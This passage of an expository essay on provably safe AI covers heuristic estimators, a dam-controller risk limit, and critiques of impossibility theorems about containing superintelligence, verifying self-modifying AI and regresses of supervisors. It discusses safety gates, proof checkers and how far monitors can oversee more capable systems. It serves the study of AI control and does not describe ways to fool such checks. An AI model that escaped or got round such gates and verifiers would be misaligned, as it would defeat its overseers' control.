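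The 2022 paper sets out requirements for a "heuristic estimator", an algorithm that takes a quantity and a list of such arguments and returns an estimate. If the quantity's value has been proved, the estimate should agree with the proof. The paper leaves finding an estimator that meets all its requirements as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This resembles a property of logical inductors, whose prices match their expected future values.

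Such estimates are attractive for safety because an argument about a network's inner workings might reveal a rare failure that testing would miss. But they are not upper bounds. Suppose the dam floods the town only if a sensor and a backup valve fail on the same day. The sensor fails one day in 1,000 and the valve one day in 2,000, so the presumption of independence gives a flood probability of 1 in 2 million per day. Then an engineer notices that both run on one power supply, which fails one day in 10,000. The estimate rises by a factor of about 200. The first estimate was reasonable given the arguments available, and it would have met a limit of one in a million.

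### A limit of one in a million

Suppose a regulator will license the dam's controller only if each run has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood. This probability is over inputs, such as rainfall, and ordinary methods can sometimes handle it.

If the controller's behaviour depends on a random 64-bit number, that number can take about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ values. A formal proof could show that at most 18 trillion of them, just under one in a million, lead to a flood in the world model. This is an ordinary theorem about a program, and a small kernel can check it. It is an example of the quantitative bounds at level 9 of the scale for verifiers, and the proof does not require the system to trust itself.

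| Method | What the regulator would get | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a count | An upper limit on the chance of a flood in the model | Evidence that the model and the checker are right |
| Testing | 95% confidence after 3 million independent runs without a flood | Assurance that conditions will stay the same |
| Reflection scheme | Proof that a coherent probability exists | Any way to compute it |
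| Logical induction | A price for "this run causes a flood" | A bound on how wrong the price is on that day |
| Reflective oracle | A yes or no to "is the chance above one in a million?" | A way to tell when the answer is final |
| Heuristic argument | A best estimate given the known arguments | A limit on how far a new argument could raise it |

Logical induction guarantees calibration only in the long run. A logical inductor could assign a probability of one in a million to each of a thousand floods that then happened, and still satisfy the criterion as long as such mistakes eventually stopped. The criterion therefore doesn't protect a regulator who has to prevent the first flood.

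The self-referential methods could be more useful for the trusted base (the model, the checker and the axioms), which the proof of the count does not cover. The chance of a flood is at most the proved limit plus the chance that the trusted base is wrong in a way that matters. If the chance of such an error is 1 in 1,000, the total could be about the same, and tightening the proved limit from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change it. Lean's record in the summer of 2026 makes an error chance below one in a million hard to defend for a single kernel. No proof in T can supply the figure for T's own soundness, so an estimator with a known error would be valuable. For now, people have to judge the figure from the checker's history, searches for bugs and the agreement of other checkers.

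## Three impossibility theorems of 2025 and 2026 and what they rule out

While some researchers looked for ways around Gödel's and Löb's theorems, others used the same mathematics to argue that provably safe AI is unattainable. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 each prove a theorem about AI systems and draw a broad conclusion about safety from it. The theorems are largely correct, but the conclusions depend on premises that a safety gate need not satisfy. All three papers trace back to an older argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds.

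### The containment argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the halting problem to argue, first in a 2016 preprint and then in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence. Their proof works like the earlier one about programs that print 1. For any program M and input I, one can write a program that runs M on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program does harm exactly when M halts on I, so an algorithm that predicted harm for every program and input would solve the halting problem.

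Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The argument depends on that last condition, because without it a gate that blocked everything would count as containment, and so would a gate that let through only programs with proofs of safety.

They consider formal verification but set it aside because it works only for restricted classes of programs, whereas a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. But a system that can run any program may still have provable limits on what it does. Suppose an AI can compute anything a computer can, and its output d reaches the valve only through the line max(0, min(x + d, 100)). The proof that the valve stays between 0 and 100 covers every integer d, so it covers whatever the AI computes.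 The AI's ability to run any program does not prevent this proof, although the property is narrow and "does not harm people" would be far harder to specify.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' illustrations has since become a counterexample. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting of any machine its size. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled whether each five-state machine halts, with a proof checked by the Coq proof assistant.

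Melo and colleagues reply to such arguments that designers can build systems to have a chosen property instead of testing arbitrary systems for it. In their simplest construction, a "judge" function checks each output of a model. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a default output that the judge accepts. Every output the system sends therefore satisfies the judge, whichever model is used. This works only if the model halts, because otherwise the judge has no output to check. Developers already cut off a language model's answer after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model in a loop can still run forever. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a counter that eventually stops the whole system.

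The title of Melo and colleagues' paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, overstates what halting achieves. A program could take a string, check whether it is a proof of a contradiction in the formal system T, and give a harmful output if it is. This program halts on every input, but the claim that it never does harm is equivalent to Con(T). Halting makes safety decidable only if the inputs also have a limited length, as they do in the neural networks that are their main example. The protection comes from the judge, which would block the harmful output whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Melo and colleagues leave aside the separate problem of whether the judge captures what people want.

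### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The systems they consider either answer a problem or abstain, and they define the properties as follows:

- A system is safe if it never gives a false answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe, on whatever grounds.
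- It is an AGI if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

In one version of the proof, the problem is to determine whether a program halts. Let A be an AI system that always gives an answer or abstains, and consider this program:

```
def g():
    if A(g) == "halts":
        while True: pass
    return 0
```

If A answers "halts", g runs forever and the answer is false. A safe A therefore never answers "halts", so g reaches its last line and halts. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that g halts, but A cannot give the correct answer. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish; there, the program examines a possible record of A's run instead of running A.

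The human proof depends on the premise that A is safe. Without it, people can conclude only that *if* A is safe, then g halts. A second machine, B, given the same premise, can follow the same steps and correctly answer "halts". B will fail on a program written to contradict B, but a person or a third machine that assumes B is safe can solve that one.

People have the same weakness. Suppose a program consults a mathematician, Alice, and runs forever if she declares that it halts, and halts otherwise. Alice cannot correctly declare that it halts, but colleagues who trust her know that it does. Compared with them, Alice would fail the paper's test for general intelligence, even though she is careful and trusted. The definition also makes a system's status depend on what people believe about it. In principle, a safe machine could qualify as an AGI until people decided to trust it, because their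 trust gives them the proof about g.

A cannot avoid this limit by taking its own safety as an axiom and answering whatever it can prove. It would then prove that g halts and answer accordingly, so g would run forever and the axiom would be false. But if its designers program A to abstain on g, it can easily prove that g halts without outputting that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to computations with a time limit, so it also applies to finite computers. Suppose the limit is a trillion steps, and a variant of g halts if A answers "this does not halt within a trillion steps" and otherwise runs forever. If A is safe, the variant does not halt in time, and the proof takes a few lines. But A has to abstain unless it spends nearly a trillion steps on the question. If it takes longer than that, it can safely give this answer, because the program has already used up its time running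 A.

The limit also holds when A is allowed to be wrong sometimes. Panigrahy and Sharan consider systems whose probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time but on which the system always abstains. This program runs the system repeatedly to estimate how it tends to answer.

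None of this is alarming for a safety gate, which refuses g, a program whose only purpose is to contradict the gate. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call the AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as AI becomes more general. That is plausible, since an agent might consult a verifier before it acts. But the contradiction arises only if the agent then does the opposite of what the verifier approved, and an ordinary agent would do what was approved.

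### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in 1989. Suppose a machine could prove exactly what human mathematicians can. It would correspond to a formal system F, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence G. But human mathematicians can see that G is true, so they can do something the machine cannot.

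The standard answer is that people can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, they would have to know that F is consistent. If F captured everything human mathematicians can prove, it would presumably be far too complicated for them to tell whether it is consistent. According to Panigrahy and Sharan, the core objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

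Their theorem avoids the objection to Lucas's argument by making the machine's soundness an explicit premise, which they call trust, and they do not try to revive his conclusion. The premise makes the argument valid, but it also leaves no special role for people, because a machine can use the same premise.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

The second of the three papers relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a string contains. The complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A million coin tosses almost certainly give a string with no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than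 n − 10 bits, so fewer than 1 string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Using a different programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount.

In 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a proof that a sound formal system can establish "K(x) > n" only for n below a limit that depends on the system. The idea comes from Berry's paradox, which Bédard states in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) using the phrase "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". The phrase has 19 syllables, so it describes a number that supposedly cannot be described in 20 or fewer.

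To turn the paradox into a theorem, we can write a program that goes through the proofs of T, stops at the first proof of "K(x) > 5,000" for some particular string x, and outputs x. Suppose this program, including the axioms of T, is 4,900 bits long. If T had such a proof, the program would output x, so K(x) would be at most 4,900 and T would have proved a falsehood. A sound T therefore has no such proof for any string, even though nearly all strings of 6,000 bits have complexity above 5,000.

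Chaitin drew a broader lesson, which he called a heuristic principle, that a set of axioms cannot prove a theorem substantially more complex than the axioms. Taken literally, this is false. Calude and Jürgensen point out in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* that Peano Arithmetic proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every number n, and the complexity of these sentences has no upper limit because n can be any number. They show that the principle holds for a different measure, a sentence's complexity minus its length.

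Chaitin also offered a weaker version, quoted in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), that one cannot prove a theorem more complex than the axioms *and know* that one has done so. Raatikainen argues in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that the limit is not a good measure of a theory's strength. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) proposes a more modest reading, that if a definition of randomness is strong enough, we cannot certify that anything is random.

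### Whether complexity puts safe actions out of reach

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies Chaitin's theorem to AI. An instance x combines an AI system's input, its output and a policy, and P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that, for all sufficiently large n, a sound T proves no statement of the form

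P(x) and K(x) > n.

From this Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. T cannot prove the combined statement for any P, because it cannot prove K(x) > n. A safety gate needs a proof only of P(x). Suppose the input is a million random bits from a sensor, the output is a valve setting of 50, and the policy allows settings from 0 to 100. The sensor data makes the instance extremely complex, but proving that it complies only requires showing that 50 lies between 0 and 100.

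The same is true whenever a program can check compliance by a finite calculation. Any T with basic arithmetic can then certify every compliant instance, however complex, because the proof can spell out the calculation. Many policies that interest Hasan, such as a minimum stopping distance for a car, could take this form. The conclusion amounts to Chaitin's heuristic principle taken literally, and it fails for the same reason.

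Other policies have compliant instances without proofs, but complexity does not distinguish those instances. For example, the program that searches T for a contradiction is two lines long, and T cannot prove it safe if T is consistent.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This is good advice, but it does not remove any limit on what T can prove. The verifier in Hasan's theorem is already a program that reads a claim and a proof, and if T has no proof of P(x), the AI has nothing to attach. The advice does change the goal, because designers who deploy only instances with proofs need the AI to find proofs for enough of the useful instances, not for every compliant one.

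Chaitin's theorem would cause trouble for a policy about randomness itself, such as one requiring a 6,000-bit encryption key to have complexity above 5,000. A gate that required a proof in T would reject every key, good or bad. Engineers would have to rely on how the key was generated. If it came from 6,000 fair coin tosses, the chance that it violates the policy is less than 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

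In a 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita makes the most sweeping claim of the three, that no algorithm can certify the safety of a system expressive enough to be an AGI, or of any verifier adequate to check it. Gumbau Mezquita calls this the "Expressivity Invariant". The argument begins with Rice's theorem, then uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 to answer the objection that real computers are finite, so one could in principle check every case.

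Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns sentences built from "for every object", "there is an object" and relations such as "x comes before y". A finite structure is a finite set of objects together with such relations. Trakhtenbrot showed that no program can list exactly the sentences true in every finite structure. This is surprising because a program can list exactly the sentences true in every structure, finite or infinite. By Gödel's completeness theorem, these are the sentences that have a proof, so a program can list them by searching for proofs.

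The proof turns halting into a question about finite structures. For any program M, we can mechanically write a sentence that describes a run of M ending in a halt, with objects standing for the time steps and memory cells. If M halts, its run provides a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure, so its negation is true in all of them. If a program could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures, we could decide whether M halts by running M while searching the list for the negation. Halting is undecidable, so no program can produce such a list.

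Gumbau Mezquita treats the structures as possible hardware configurations and the sentence as a safety specification. Checking one fixed configuration is possible in principle, though it may take far too long. But no algorithm can determine, for every specification, whether it holds on all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a verifier cannot be sound, complete and fast at the same time, and argues that Melo and colleagues have therefore only moved the difficulty elsewhere.

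A safety gate can be incomplete. As with Rice's theorem, an individual specification may still have a short proof. For example, a single induction proves that the earlier program that prints 0 forever never prints 1, however much memory the machine has. A gate for the dam also needs to cover only the hardware at the dam, not all finite hardware. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AI that modifies itself could turn into any possible configuration.

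### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The main theorem is that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property. Rice's theorem requires the property to be non-trivial, so Gumbau Mezquita assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Another condition is that programs with the same behaviour still behave alike after modification.

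Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether Φ(x) will be safe, even when people know that x is. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program counts as "safe" if it halts on every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. The modified program is never safe, so anyone who knows that x is safe can answer "no". The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can decide whether x itself is safe.

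The conclusion does hold for some other modifications. For any program M, consider a second program that receives a number n and prints 1 if M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. Both outputs are harmless, so the second program is safe. Suppose a modification replaces every 1 with a harmful output. The modified program is safe only if M never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. So no algorithm can predict the effects of arbitrary modifications in general.

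Now suppose that a fixed checker outside the AI allows a modification only with a proof in T that the new version is safe, and that the AI otherwise keeps its current version. If the first version is safe and T is sound, every later version is safe, by induction. The permitted modifications never turn a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem's main premise no longer holds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts a similar point about monitors that permit only a small, fixed set of modifications, writing that the impossibility result then "simply does not apply", though this limits self-improvement. The rule also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the checker stays the same.

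Gumbau Mezquita is less satisfied with proof-carrying code, partly because nothing guarantees that the AI can certify itself again after each change. That is true, but a failed attempt leaves the safe old version in place. The AI also has to wait for the checker to finish before running the new version, or it will act for a time without a guarantee. The gate guarantees that any changes the AI makes are safe, but nobody can say in advance how far the AI will improve before it runs out of changes it can prove safe.

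### The regress of verifiers

Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding AI supervisors never solves the problem of who supervises the supervisor, because the one at the top always lacks a certificate. An adequate supervisor of an AGI must itself be an AGI, since a weaker one can inspect only a limited part of the AGI's behaviour.

The point about weak supervisors is a good argument against relying on tests. Suppose testers try the inputs from 0 to t in round t, so that each round adds one input. A system that changes between rounds could, in round t, behave well on every input up to t and badly on all later ones. It would pass every test despite being unsafe in every round.

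But a proof checker reads a proof instead of sampling behaviour, and a short proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the valve controller's does. A 300-line checker can therefore verify claims about an AI vastly more capable than itself. The regress theorem also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, and a fixed checker doesn't. The chain of supervisors can therefore end at a small checker that people have read, or at one such as con-leche, whose correctness proof rests on an assumption about set theory. Gumbau Mezquita is right that the chain doesn't end in an unconditional certificate, since people still have to trust the checker and its logic.

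### The cost of refusing safe systems

These results confirm that no sound verifier is complete for all programs, so a sound gate that checks arbitrary programs will refuse some safe ones, however capable AI becomes. None of the theorems shows that such a gate would approve an unsafe system, or that it would refuse many systems that people want.

The size of this loss in practice is therefore an empirical question, and none of these papers measures it. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges the loss, and Melo and colleagues mention that replacing a model's outputs may make it less accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their results concern the worst case and that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

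The benchmarks for verified code do not supply the figure either, since an agent can fail to prove a specification that has a proof. A better measurement would start with useful systems known to be safe on other grounds, such as an exhaustive check or a proof in a stronger logic. Researchers could then count how many the gate rejects and try to separate those without a proof in T from those whose proof the AI failed to find. Even this count would miss the systems that designers never submit because they chose a simpler, less capable design that is easier to prove safe.
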